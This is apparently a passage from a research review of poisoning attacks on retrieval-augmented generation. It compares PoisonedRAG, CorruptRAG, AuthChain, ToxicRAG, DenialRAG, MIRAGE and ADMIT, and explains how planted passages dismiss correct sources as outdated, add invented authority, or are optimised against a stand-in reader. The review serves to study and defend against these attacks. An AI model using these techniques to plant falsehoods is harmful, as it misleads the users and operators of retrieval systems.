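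Zou and colleagues used the setting in the top row. In their black-box attack on Natural Questions, planted passages filled 96% of the places, leaving an average of 0.2 clean passages per question, so at most a fifth of the questions had any clean passage in the prompt. On HotpotQA, practically none did. These success rates mostly show that a model follows planted passages when nothing in the prompt contradicts them, and Xie and colleagues had already found this for coherent text. The rates are little evidence of whether a model would follow a false passage over a correct one.

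The attacker's share of the passages that support an answer can also be larger than its share of the prompt, because many clean passages are on the right subject but don't answer the question. If there are $n$ planted passages and $c$ clean ones that support the correct answer, the attacker's share of these is $n/(n+c)$. With one planted passage among ten and two clean passages that give the correct answer, that share is a third, although the attacker wrote only a tenth of the prompt. This may be why larger prompts dilute the attack less than expected. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, of which at most five were planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.

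They also varied the number of planted passages among the five that the reader received:

| Planted passages among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Repetition clearly helps, but the first planted passage raises the success rate more than any later one, and a reader that followed the majority of the prompt would not be fooled by one passage in five. The results make more sense if we count only the passages that support either the correct answer or the target answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the top five results for most of their Natural Questions items contained only one passage supporting the correct answer. With one correct passage, a reader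 that picked at random among the passages supporting either answer would give the target answer 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% of the time as the number of planted passages rose from one to four. The measured rates on Natural Questions are 48%, 76%, 84% and 90%. The two studies used different questions and readers, so the match is only suggestive, but it is about the strongest evidence for this view.

### When the corpus holds more correct passages

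The same benchmark provides a harder test, with 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question sets, GPT-4o-mini as the default reader and *k* = 5. Seven attacks are designed to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. The other six are designed to make it refuse to answer, three of them only when the question contains a trigger phrase.

The researchers enlarged each corpus in two steps, adding first 5 and then 30 passages per question that supported the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote these passages, and the researchers copied the question to the front of each one, so the correct side now used the attacker's own retrieval trick. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions for six of the targeted attacks, with the attacker's share of the retrieved passages in brackets:

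| Attack | Original corpus | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (96%) | 11% (48%) | 3% (19%) |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% (96%) | 15% (53%) | 5% (24%) |
| AGGD | 51% (78%) | 4% (20%) | 0% (7%) |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% (91%) | 16% (20%) | 8% (8%) |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% (86%) | 14% (7%) | 0% (0%) |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% (95%) | 50% (40%) | 20% (17%) |

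AGGD is a white-box attack that uses a more efficient gradient search than HotFlip. Zhang and colleagues designed the two CorruptRAG attacks to work with one poisoned passage per question. CorruptRAG-AS fills in a fixed template, and CorruptRAG-AK has a language model rewrite the result as ordinary prose.

Nearly every attack became much less effective when the researchers added five correct passages per question. The success rates of the three attacks that try to make the system refuse ordinary questions fell from between 59% and 87% to 5% or less. This partly supports the retrieval view, because the correct passages pushed poisoned ones out of the top five. It also suggests that an operator gains some protection just by storing many passages that give the right answer.

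CorruptRAG-AK is the exception, because retrieval and repetition do not easily explain its results. With five correct passages added, it made up a smaller share of the prompt than black-box PoisonedRAG (40% against 48%) but succeeded more than four times as often (50% against 11%). The random-choice rule that fitted the earlier figures does not fit these. If the remaining passages support the correct answer, the rule predicts success rates of about 48% for PoisonedRAG, which is too high, and about 40% for CorruptRAG-AK, which is too low. Something in the text of the passages must account for the difference.

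Even before the corpus grew, PoisonedRAG succeeded only 62% of the time, although its planted passages filled 96% of the places in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues traced much of this shortfall to the model that wrote the false paragraphs. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead of GPT-4o-mini, success against the same reader rose to 84%, while the share of planted passages in the prompt fell slightly, to 93%. The quality of the writing can therefore change the success rate by about 20 percentage points even when planted passages fill nearly the whole prompt. This conflicts with the earlier indication that small models write the paragraphs just as well, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini often failed to produce a usable paragraph within the allowed attempts.

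The benchmark's introduction names CorruptRAG-AS as the attack that survives in the enlarged corpora, but the results show that it is AK. AS passages were retrieved much less often in the enlarged corpora. After the first enlargement, they made up 7% of retrieved passages, or 0.35 per question, so at most 35% of questions can have had one in the prompt. AS succeeded on 14% of all questions, which is at least two in five of those where it was retrieved. The retrieval view explains why AS's overall success rate collapsed, but not why AS remained so effective when it was retrieved.

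Several features of the benchmark limit how widely this result applies. Its retrieval scores imply that the researchers planted five passages per question for every attack, including the two designed to use only one. Five of its eight authors also wrote the CorruptRAG paper, so the best-performing attack is largely their own. The added passages are artificial, since ordinary web pages do not begin with the user's question, and the readers date from 2025 or earlier. However, CorruptRAG-AK beat black-box PoisonedRAG on the moderately enlarged Natural Questions corpus with all ten readers tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. It also beat PoisonedRAG on the other four question sets with the default reader.

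Retrieving more passages also showed the difference. In the original corpus, most attacks stayed effective as *k* rose from 5 to 30, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the moderately enlarged corpus, a larger *k* retrieved more poisoned passages, but only the two CorruptRAG attacks became more effective.

### Questions the attacker has not seen

All of these attacks copy the exact question into the planted passage, which makes the passage easy to retrieve. The attacker has to know what people will ask, but the wording can differ somewhat. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the users' questions after the passages were planted, black-box success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO.

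*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Of the twelve earlier attacks it compares, six need the exact question and seven need the retriever's gradients. The attacker in *MIRAGE* has neither and may plant only one document. The attacker starts from a public source document, such as a medical guideline, and wants the system to contradict facts in it.

The method has three phases. In the first, a language model extracts the source's factual claims and writes questions about them as six kinds of user might ask them, from a novice to an analyst. The six kinds follow information scientist David Ellis's model of how people search for information. The language model also rewrites the source with some facts changed. In the second phase, it works some of the questions into the false document's prose. Chen and colleagues limit how many it uses, because too many would read oddly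 and blur the document's vector, which could make the document harder to retrieve for any one question.

In the last phase the model revises the document repeatedly, guided by a score that combines the two conditions:

$$S(d) = \lambda_{\mathrm{ret}}\,\hat{S}_{\mathrm{ret}}(d) + \lambda_{\mathrm{mis}}\,\hat{S}_{\mathrm{mis}}(d), \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{ret}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{mis}} = 1$$

The retrieval term measures how similar the draft $d$ is to a sample of the invented questions, according to a stand-in retriever. The misleading term measures how often a stand-in reader adopts the false claim when it receives both the draft and the genuine source document, presented in both orders. PoisonedRAG's test gave the model only the false text.

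MIRAGE supports the part of this view that concerns retrieval. When the attacker cannot copy the question, getting a document retrieved becomes a serious problem, and much of MIRAGE's first two phases goes into solving it. But repetition plays no part with a single document, and the score rewards a draft for beating the correct source. Chen and colleagues report that MIRAGE outperforms earlier attacks on three sets of long specialist documents, and that each component contributes. Because MIRAGE improves retrieval and persuasion together, its overall success does not show which matters more.

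### Several attackers, one question

If getting retrieved matters most, the attack that is best at it should win when several attackers promote different wrong answers to the same question. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks in this situation in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In each round, they gave at least two attackers different wrong answers to the same question. They then repeated the round with every possible assignment of those answers, so that no attacker benefited from having an easier wrong answer.

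| Attack | Success alone | Success in competition | Retrieval score alone | Retrieval score in competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The other two attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in competition. Only GASLITE, a gradient-based attack on vector search, kept its passages in the results and most of its success. White-box PoisonedRAG nearly matched GASLITE when there was no competing attack, but lost four-fifths of its retrieval score in competition. Copying the question into a passage gives no advantage over a rival attacker who has done the same or better.

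Chen and colleagues also gave each attack a strength $\theta$, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their contests:

$$P(A_i \text{ beats } A_j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

With a score of 1.69 to white-box PoisonedRAG's 0.11, GASLITE would be expected to win about 83% of contests between them. The researchers conclude that the text that secures retrieval is the most important part of an attack when resources are limited. AdvDecoding's results support this conclusion. Its false content is weaker than black-box PoisonedRAG's, but it usually wins because the retriever ranks it higher.

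Chen and colleagues' results do not completely fit the retrieval view. CorpusPoison had a better retrieval score in competition than white-box PoisonedRAG, yet it succeeded half as often. When they placed each attack's best passage directly in the prompt, so that retrieval no longer mattered, GASLITE still came out ahead. The contest also mainly tests which of several false passages gets into a crowded prompt and prevails there, whereas an attacker with a single passage and no rivals has to overcome the correct answer.

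## The view that the attack works by discrediting the correct answer

An attacker with a single passage cannot outnumber the clean passages, and by the random-choice rule described earlier, it should usually lose once two or more of them support the correct answer. On the discrediting view, the attacker can still win by giving the reader a reason to disregard the other passages. If the reader believes that every source crediting Greg Wise is out of date, their number hardly matters. Korn calls this "meta-epistemic framing", because the attacker makes a claim about which sources deserve trust as well as a claim about the film.

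A small change to the earlier rule expresses the idea. With $n$ planted and $c$ correct passages as before, suppose that the reader gives each correct passage a weight $w$ relative to a planted one. The predicted success rate is then

$$\frac{n}{n + w\,c}$$

With $w = 1$, the rule simply counts passages. As $w$ approaches 0, the number of correct passages stops mattering. The rule is a simplification that omits the reader's memory, but it can be used to compare attacks made against different numbers of correct passages.

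### Four ways to write the passage

Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one passage per question. One can be enough because few of the top five passages usually support the correct answer. In the first version, CorruptRAG-AS, the attacker fills in a fixed template with the question, a claim that the correct answer is an error from outdated texts, and a claim that the latest data confirm the target answer. On the Willoughby question, the attacker would claim that many old sources wrongly credit Greg Wise and that the newest data show it was Hugh Grant.

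In the second version, CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the template as about 30 words of prose, with up to five attempts to produce a text that works on a test model. The rewriting is meant to make the falsehood useful for related questions too. A template that gives "Hugh Grant" as the answer to one question may not help with a yes-or-no question about whether Grant played Willoughby, but a full sentence stating that he did might. However, in the examples Zhang and colleagues print, the "fluent" version keeps the template's structure and most of its words.

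By contrast, the attacker in AuthChain, the method from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), leaves the other sources alone. The attacker uses a language model to identify what kind of answer the question needs, which entities it mentions and how they are related, and then to write a passage covering all of them. The attacker uses a second prompt to check the passage for gaps and request revisions, then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. An AuthChain passage about Willoughby would connect the film, its year, the character and Hugh Grant in one self-contained account, without mentioning Greg Wise, and cite a film archive's newly updated cast record.

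Lu and colleagues' attack, ToxicRAG, combines a dismissal of the old answer with claims of authority. A language model invents a short series of events that supposedly changed the accepted answer and up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse the new one, then joins them into a paragraph of at most 220 words. In the Willoughby passage, the rediscovered studio contracts are the invented cause of the change, and the film archives are the institutions said to endorse the new answer.

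In DenialRAG, the attacker claims that the correct answer was never right and explains how the mistake arose. In the paper's worked example, a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but the attacker gives the number as 24 and blames the lower figure on summaries that counted a two-part finale once. For Willoughby, the attacker might blame an early press sheet that swapped two actors' roles. *DenialRAG* contrasts this approach with earlier attacks, which it describes as avoiding the correct answer or treating it only indirectly. That is true of PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, but the CorruptRAG template also names the correct answer and calls it incorrect, though without the specific story about the error that DenialRAG adds.

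### One passage against several correct ones

Zhang and colleagues tested CorruptRAG on four GPT models, with one planted passage and *k* = 5. Across three question sets, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, while black-box PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage, succeeded on 52% to 83%. Retrieval cannot explain the gap, because the retriever returned at least 95% of the planted passages in both attacks. The retriever also returned nearly all the passages from an older attack that optimises text only for retrieval, but those passages produced the target answer for at most 10% of questions.

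With so few correct passages in the top five, though, these results show little about whether one passage can beat many. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test with GPT-4o mini. They added five passages supporting the correct answer for each question and raised *k* to ten, so that all five could reach the reader along with the planted one. The table gives success rates before and after:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
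|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

Under plain counting, the attack would succeed at most 17% of the time if the reader received all five added passages. PoisonedRAG's success rate was at or below that figure. To produce CorruptRAG's 80% on Natural Questions, $w$ would have to be about 0.05, so that each correct passage counted a twentieth as much as the planted one. This is the best single piece of evidence for the discrediting view.

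CorruptRAG did less well in the enlarged corpora of the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but there the added passages pushed much of the poison out of the five-passage prompt. The test with a ten-passage prompt had room for passages supporting both answers, so it is better evidence about persuasion. Korn also found that CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 82% of questions in a plain system with *k* = 10, but on only 24% in the most resistant of four system designs.

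A test in *DenialRAG* points the same way. The test always included the false passage in the prompt and varied the number of clean passages from none to 19. As the number increased from none to 19, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% against Mistral 7B and fell from 86% to 83% against Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the false passage's position among five passages made no consistent difference either. Many of the 19 clean passages probably did not answer the question, and so did not offer a competing answer to the false one.

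Attacking the other passages is not the only way to lower $w$. Because it is a relative weight, the attacker can also make the planted passage look more trustworthy, as AuthChain does. To test this, the researchers behind *One Shot Dominance* took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. They replaced the correct answer with a wrong one in genuine documents, then made a second version of each with added signals of authority. They mixed these false documents with correct ones in different proportions:

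| Reader | Plain false documents, half correct | Plain false documents, three-quarters correct | With authority, half correct | With authority, three-quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.6% | 7.6% | 71.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 55.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.5% | 55.5% | 46.1% |

If the models only counted documents, the expected rates would be 50% and 25%. The plain false documents did worse than that, presumably because the models already knew the answers. The versions with authority did better, even though they didn't criticise the correct documents. Authority may not explain all of the difference. As in the earlier name-swapping studies, the plain versions may have been incoherent, and the language model that wrote the second version had the chance to produce a more convincing text around the false answer.

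The other half of AuthChain, the self-contained chain of evidence, also works for true claims. When the researchers restructured documents supporting the correct answer into such chains and mixed them with an equal share of false documents, average accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%.

### Equal budgets, unequal success

Most attacks come with their own recommended number of passages, which makes published success rates hard to compare. Lu and colleagues gave every attack one passage per question and *k* = 5. These are their results on Natural Questions:

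| Attack | Success rate across four readers | Questions where a planted passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 30–46% | 90% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58% | 85% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 74% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 65% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 47% |

For every attack, the retriever returned at least one planted passage for every question. The higher an attack's passages ranked in the search results, the less often the attack succeeded, so a better rank does not explain ToxicRAG's effectiveness.

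AuthChain's results are hard to explain under a strict version of the discrediting view, because it beat both forms of CorruptRAG here and on HotpotQA even though CorruptRAG attacks the correct answer and AuthChain does not. ToxicRAG, which uses both methods, did best on HotpotQA too, with 74% to 80% against AuthChain's 67% to 70%. Its lead almost disappeared on MS MARCO, where it reached 61% to 63% and CorruptRAG-AK reached 58% to 62%. The retriever returned a planted passage for only 66% of MS MARCO questions under ToxicRAG, compared with 88% under PoisonedRAG, so a long story can make a planted passage less likely to be retrieved.

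The experiment has serious limits, most of which Lu and colleagues state themselves. For Natural Questions, they indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages for 100 questions, little more than one per question. The 100 planted passages made up almost half the corpus, and on average more than two of the five passages retrieved were planted, many of them presumably for other questions. A typical prompt therefore contained one relevant false passage and roughly one relevant true one. This is a fair test of which passage the reader prefers, but it does not test whether a false passage can prevail when true ones outnumber it.

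The four readers were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and some of ToxicRAG's successes suggest that they had little resistance to begin with. In one example, a reader repeats the claim that a wrist sprain gives people the ability to fly. Lu and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so they do not show how often this happens. The paper also includes a failure, in which the reader declined to answer a question about the seasons on Uranus both before and after the attack.

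Each figure comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues drew the questions separately for each attack, so the scores could vary considerably by chance. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, for example, ToxicRAG scored 88% in the main comparison and 71% in a later experiment with the same stated settings. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of 5 to 9 points over AuthChain, so the ranking of those two is uncertain. It is much smaller than ToxicRAG's lead of 45 to 58 points over PoisonedRAG. Passage length could still explain some of that larger lead, because Lu and colleagues did not equalise it and ToxicRAG did better with passages of 150 to 250 words than with some of the shorter ones.

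### Which part of the passage does the work

The equal-budget comparison cannot show whether ToxicRAG's invented cause, its institutions or its dismissal of the old answer explains the difference in results, and Lu and colleagues did not remove these parts one at a time. Varying the number of institutions from 5 to 25 had little effect, and extra rounds of revision added little.

*DenialRAG* contains the test that is missing there. The researchers removed or altered one part of the passage at a time and measured success on four readers: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Averaged over the three question sets, the results were:

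| Version of the passage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 75.3% |
| Denial reduced to one sentence | 70.7% |
| Denial that does not name the correct answer | 66.5% |
| Key terms from the question removed | 65.2% |
| Denial moved to the last sentence | 63.3% |
| No denial | 58.2% |

Removing the denial reduced success more than removing any other part of the attack. Success fell on every reader, by 12 points on DeepSeek and 18 to 19 points on the other three. A single sentence of denial preserved most of the benefit, so the rejection matters more than the explanation of how the error arose. But a passage with no denial still succeeded 58% of the time, about three-quarters of the full attack's success rate.

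The order of the sentences matters too. *DenialRAG* suggests that the reader needs to meet the denial early, before it settles on the correct answer. Moving the denial to the end may also weaken the attack by making the correct answer the last one the reader sees. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit both explanations. When they reversed the two sentences of CorruptRAG-AS, so that it ended by dismissing the correct answer, its success rate fell from 97% to 88% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 82% on MS MARCO, partly because retrieval was slightly poorer. The success rate of the rewritten version, CorruptRAG-AK, barely changed.

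Zhang and colleagues deleted "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" and "correct" from CorruptRAG one at a time, and the attack's success rate never fell by more than 6 points. This shows only that the attack does not seem to depend on any one of these words, because each shortened version still presented one answer as preferable to the other.

The copied question affects persuasion as well as retrieval. When Zhang and colleagues moved it from the beginning of the CorruptRAG-AS passage to the end, the retriever still returned the passage for 98% of Natural Questions items, but the attack's success rate dropped from 97% to 78%. This supports what Zou and colleagues suspected about PoisonedRAG, and it means that such a passage does not divide neatly into a part for the retriever and a part for the reader.

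AuthChain's two parts have different effects to some extent. The chain of evidence mainly gets the passage retrieved, and the institution and date in the authority text do more to change the answer. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned the chain alone 93% of the time, and the chain succeeded on 62% of questions, averaged over six readers. The retriever returned the authority text alone only 65% of the time, but it succeeded on 55% of questions. If all the successes came from retrieved passages, the authority text changed the answer about 85% of the time when it reached the reader, and the chain about 66%. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned each part 99% of the time, the authority text succeeded on 77% of questions and the chain on 73%. Together, the two parts succeeded on 78% of questions on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA.

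### Outdated, or never true

If discrediting the correct answer were enough, the DenialRAG attack should work on any reader that follows retrieved text. *DenialRAG* reports results for eight readers, using one planted passage, *k* = 5 and only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. The table shows averages over the three question sets. "Direct injection" is a simpler attack that presses the reader to give the wrong answer, much as a command would.

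| Reader | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | Direct injection | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 79% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 73% | 87% | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47% | 60% | 88% | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
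| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |

DenialRAG was the best attack on Mistral 7B by a clear margin and was close to the best on several other models. On GPT-5.5, explaining the supposed error gave it no clear advantage over PoisonedRAG, which asserts the wrong answer and ignores the correct one. DenialRAG scored 44% on Natural Questions, 44% on HotpotQA and 31% on MS MARCO, compared with 46%, 46% and 30% for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG-AK scored 76%, 91% and 69% on the same model and datasets.

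One possible explanation is that naming the correct answer reminds a knowledgeable reader of it. A model that might have accepted a passage about Hugh Grant could recall the real cast list once it sees Greg Wise's name. This is plausible in light of related research by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), who asked eight models questions such as what is *not* the capital of Spain in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* In 37% to 71% of the cases where a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one. Models did this more often when they were more confident in the original answer. After examining the inner workings of several open models, Yoon and colleagues concluded that negation mostly weakens the original answer and promotes some alternative, and that the weakening can fail when the original answer has strong support.

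The analogy is loose, because a poisoned passage supplies the alternative answer and a negated question does not. The attack results are also evidence against the reminder explanation. In the ablation, naming the correct answer raised average attack success by about 9 points, and by 11 on GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.5 was not among the four readers tested, so naming the correct answer could still backfire on that model. But CorruptRAG-AK also names the correct answer, and it was the most successful attack on GPT-5.5, which suggests that a reminder is not enough to defeat an attack.

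*DenialRAG* offers a better explanation, based on the reason given for rejecting the correct answer. A reader model with reliable knowledge can check the claim that 23 was always the wrong number of episodes, but it has more difficulty checking the claim that newer data have replaced an old figure, because the figure could have changed after the model's training ended.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) provides indirect support. Lai and Huang gave models one false passage about a news event and let them use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of questions about events after it. The figures for o4-mini were 33.9% and 80.5%. Both models lost most of their resistance when they could not have learned the answer in training. An attacker who claims that an answer has recently changed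 tries to make the model treat an old question like one about an event after its cutoff. However, Lai and Huang tested one passage against the model's memory and did not include correct passages in the same prompt.

That leaves the question of why the reader would also disregard correct passages in its prompt. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied real cases in which official advice or rules had changed, with no attacker involved. For 50 such changes, they showed models a genuine old document and asked the same question as of a date before the change and a date after it. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. Once the prompt also stated when the old document had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

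This partly fills the gap noted earlier in the evidence on recency. A recent date may do little by itself, but large models respond very strongly to an explicit statement that other evidence has expired. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, that statement was true and the models were right to follow it, whereas CorruptRAG supplies a false one. Sensitivity to such statements lets a system handle a withdrawn medical guideline, but it could also make the system vulnerable to false ones. Training a model to ignore them all would make it worse at its ordinary work.

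A weakness of this explanation is that many of the facts under attack cannot go out of date, such as the cast of a 1995 film or, in one CorruptRAG example, the host and winner of the first football World Cup. A reader that checked whether the fact could have changed would reject the claim that it had. If GPT-5.5 accepts such claims, it is probably responding to the statement that other sources are outdated without making that check. The CorruptRAG template also calls the correct answer incorrect, so the difference between "outdated" and "never true" is less sharp in the passages than in the explanation.

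The comparison also cannot rule out the effect of other differences between the two attacks. A CorruptRAG-AK passage is shorter than a DenialRAG passage and makes its point sooner. It might also work partly as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested that possibility on GPT-4 Turbo by adding a warning to ignore instructions in the text that followed. On Natural Questions, success fell from 78% to 63% for a direct injection, but only from 93% to 92% for CorruptRAG-AK. The model is apparently not responding to the passage as an ordinary command.

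*DenialRAG*'s results are somewhat uncertain because it relies on string matching, which can undercount or overcount successes. When Zhang and colleagues checked MS MARCO answers by hand, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 73%, compared with 58% by string matching. CorruptRAG-AK's was 96% by hand and 93% by string matching. A similar error would exaggerate CorruptRAG's lead by about 12 points, which is only part of the 30 to 45 points that separate the two attacks on GPT-5.5.

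A larger concern is that results for the same attack vary widely between studies. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o as the reader, Zhang and colleagues measured 85% for CorruptRAG-AK, while *DenialRAG* reports 44%. AuthChain scored 81% in its original study and 51% in *DenialRAG*. All three studies used the same retriever and *k* = 5. *DenialRAG* excludes questions that the system got wrong before the attack, which would lower the figures somewhat, and it had to produce its own versions of the rival passages. Neither difference obviously explains a drop of 30 or 40 points.

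The GPT-5.5 result needs repeating for the same reason. A direct test would keep the questions and passage length fixed and vary only the stated reason for rejecting the correct answer: that it is outdated, that it was always wrong, or no reason given. Including facts that can change and facts that cannot would show whether a strong reader checks the claimed update or accepts it.

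## The view that the attack works by fitting itself to the evidence beside it

An attacker needs only the question, the correct answer and a wrong one to write a CorruptRAG or DenialRAG passage. The attacker can call every other source outdated or mistaken without reading any of them. On the third account, an optimised passage responds to the specific evidence in those sources, which is possible if the attacker can work out roughly what the clean passages will contain.

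The difference shows in how an attacker tests a draft. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker accepts a passage $P$ once a test model gives the target answer $R$ from that passage alone:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q,\; \{P\}\big) = R$$

On the fitting view, the draft should pass a harder test:

$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q,\; \{P\}\cup\hat{C}\big) = R$$

The proxy evidence $\hat{C}$ is the attacker's estimate of the clean passages that the real system will retrieve. The MIRAGE attacker runs a similar test but already has a genuine source document. An attacker who starts with only a question has to guess what the system will retrieve.

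The attacker can use this estimate to rebut the clean evidence, for instance by explaining why a particular cast list credits Greg Wise. Or the attacker can leave the clean evidence unchallenged and add a claim that changes the conclusion. That suits a question such as who runs a company, where an invented resignation makes the true answer look out of date, but it is less obvious how it could work for the cast of a 1995 film.

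### How ADMIT tests a falsehood beside the truth

*ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, since revised) presents an attack on fact-checking systems. Such a system receives a claim, retrieves passages and returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", with a short justification. The attacker knows the claim and wants the system to return the opposite of the correct verdict.

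The attacker first searches the web using LOKI, an open-source fact-checking tool running on GPT-4o. LOKI turns the claim into search queries, collects snippets from the results and labels each one as supporting, refuting or irrelevant. The attacker keeps up to five snippets that oppose the target verdict. If the search finds too few, the attacker fills the gaps with irrelevant snippets, and if it finds very little, a language model writes the missing evidence.

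For each poisoned passage, the attacker draws three of these snippets and gives them to a stand-in fact-checker, which returns a verdict and its reasons. A generator model then explains why the attack has failed so far, proposes a new approach and writes a passage of at most 50 words. GPT-4o serves as both the fact-checker and the generator. The fact-checker checks the claim again with the snippets and the new passage. If it returns the target verdict, the attacker keeps the passage. Otherwise the generator tries again, up to 50 times, and the only feedback it gets is that the draft failed.

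After every third attempt, the attacker clears the generator's memory, because a model given a long list of failures tends to make only small edits. If all 50 attempts fail, the attacker plants the last draft anyway. Finally, the attacker puts LOKI's search queries at the front of the passage, which helps the retriever find the passage without tying it to a single wording of the claim.

In one example, the claim is that the capital of the Netherlands is not Amsterdam. The proxy evidence lists Amsterdam as the capital and The Hague as the administrative centre. The generator first denied outright that Amsterdam was the capital, but the stand-in still judged the claim false. Drafts about historical reforms and legal technicalities also failed. The generator succeeded when it kept Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but described The Hague as the capital in practice. Wu and colleagues suggest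 that the yes-or-no feedback may steer the generator towards ambiguities in the evidence, but they present this as one case, not a general mechanism.

The successful draft used one half of the proxy evidence against the other, but it also confirmed that Amsterdam is the capital. The verdict "supported" therefore doesn't follow from the draft, and the stand-in reached it through a reasoning error that the draft only made easier.

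Other ADMIT passages fit the clean evidence much less well. The passage generated for the claim that sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising cites a made-up leaked ministry report of stable sea levels, which flatly contradicts the clean evidence. Llama 3.3 70B's answer accepted the report. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, mentioned it, but their answers followed the clean evidence.

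### Success with one passage and with five

The researchers tested 100 claims from each of four collections: FEVER (general knowledge), SciFact, Climate-FEVER and HealthVer (health). GPT-4o had judged every claim correctly from clean passages. With five poisoned passages and *k* = 10, the attack produced the target verdict 75% of the time on average across 11 readers, none newer than early 2025. With *k* = 5, the average was 86%.

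Much of that higher figure comes from crowding out clean passages. With *k* = 5, the third and fourth poisoned passages raised success by about 5 and 3 points, but the fifth, which could displace the last clean passage, raised it by 15.5. Even an attacker who has tested every draft against contrary evidence gains a lot by removing that evidence from the prompt.

The next table compares three attacks with *k* = 10. It averages the published results over the four collections and three readers (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o1-mini):

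| Attack | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIT | 46% | 69% |
| CorruptRAG | 43% | 45% |
| PoisonedRAG | 38% | 55% |

The retriever returned at least 99% of the passages from all three attacks, so retrieval doesn't explain the differences between them. With five passages, ADMIT is well ahead. With one passage, it barely beats CorruptRAG's generic claim that other sources are out of date. CorruptRAG came that close despite being at a disadvantage, since Wu and colleagues had to convert it from question answering to fact-checking and gave it a single attempt at each passage.

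ADMIT's larger gain from extra passages might come from their variety. Each ADMIT passage is written to respond to a different sample of snippets, whereas five CorruptRAG passages all raise much the same objection.

### Reading the evidence or testing against it

Wu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, with GPT-4o as the reader and five poisoned passages among ten:

| Version | FEVER | HealthVer | SciFact | Climate-FEVER |
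|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63% | 59% | 82% | 67% |
| One attempt per passage | 51% | 44% | 65% | 59% |
| 50 attempts, memory never cleared | 55% | 43% | 72% | 58% |
| Proxy evidence written by a language model | 74% | 42% | 78% | 63% |

Limiting the generator to one attempt lowered performance by 13 points on average. Allowing 50 attempts without clearing the memory recovered only about 2 of those points, so extra attempts helped little unless the generator could abandon a failing line of argument. Depending on the collection, only 26% to 46% of passages passed the test on the first attempt, and 19% to 44% used up all 50.

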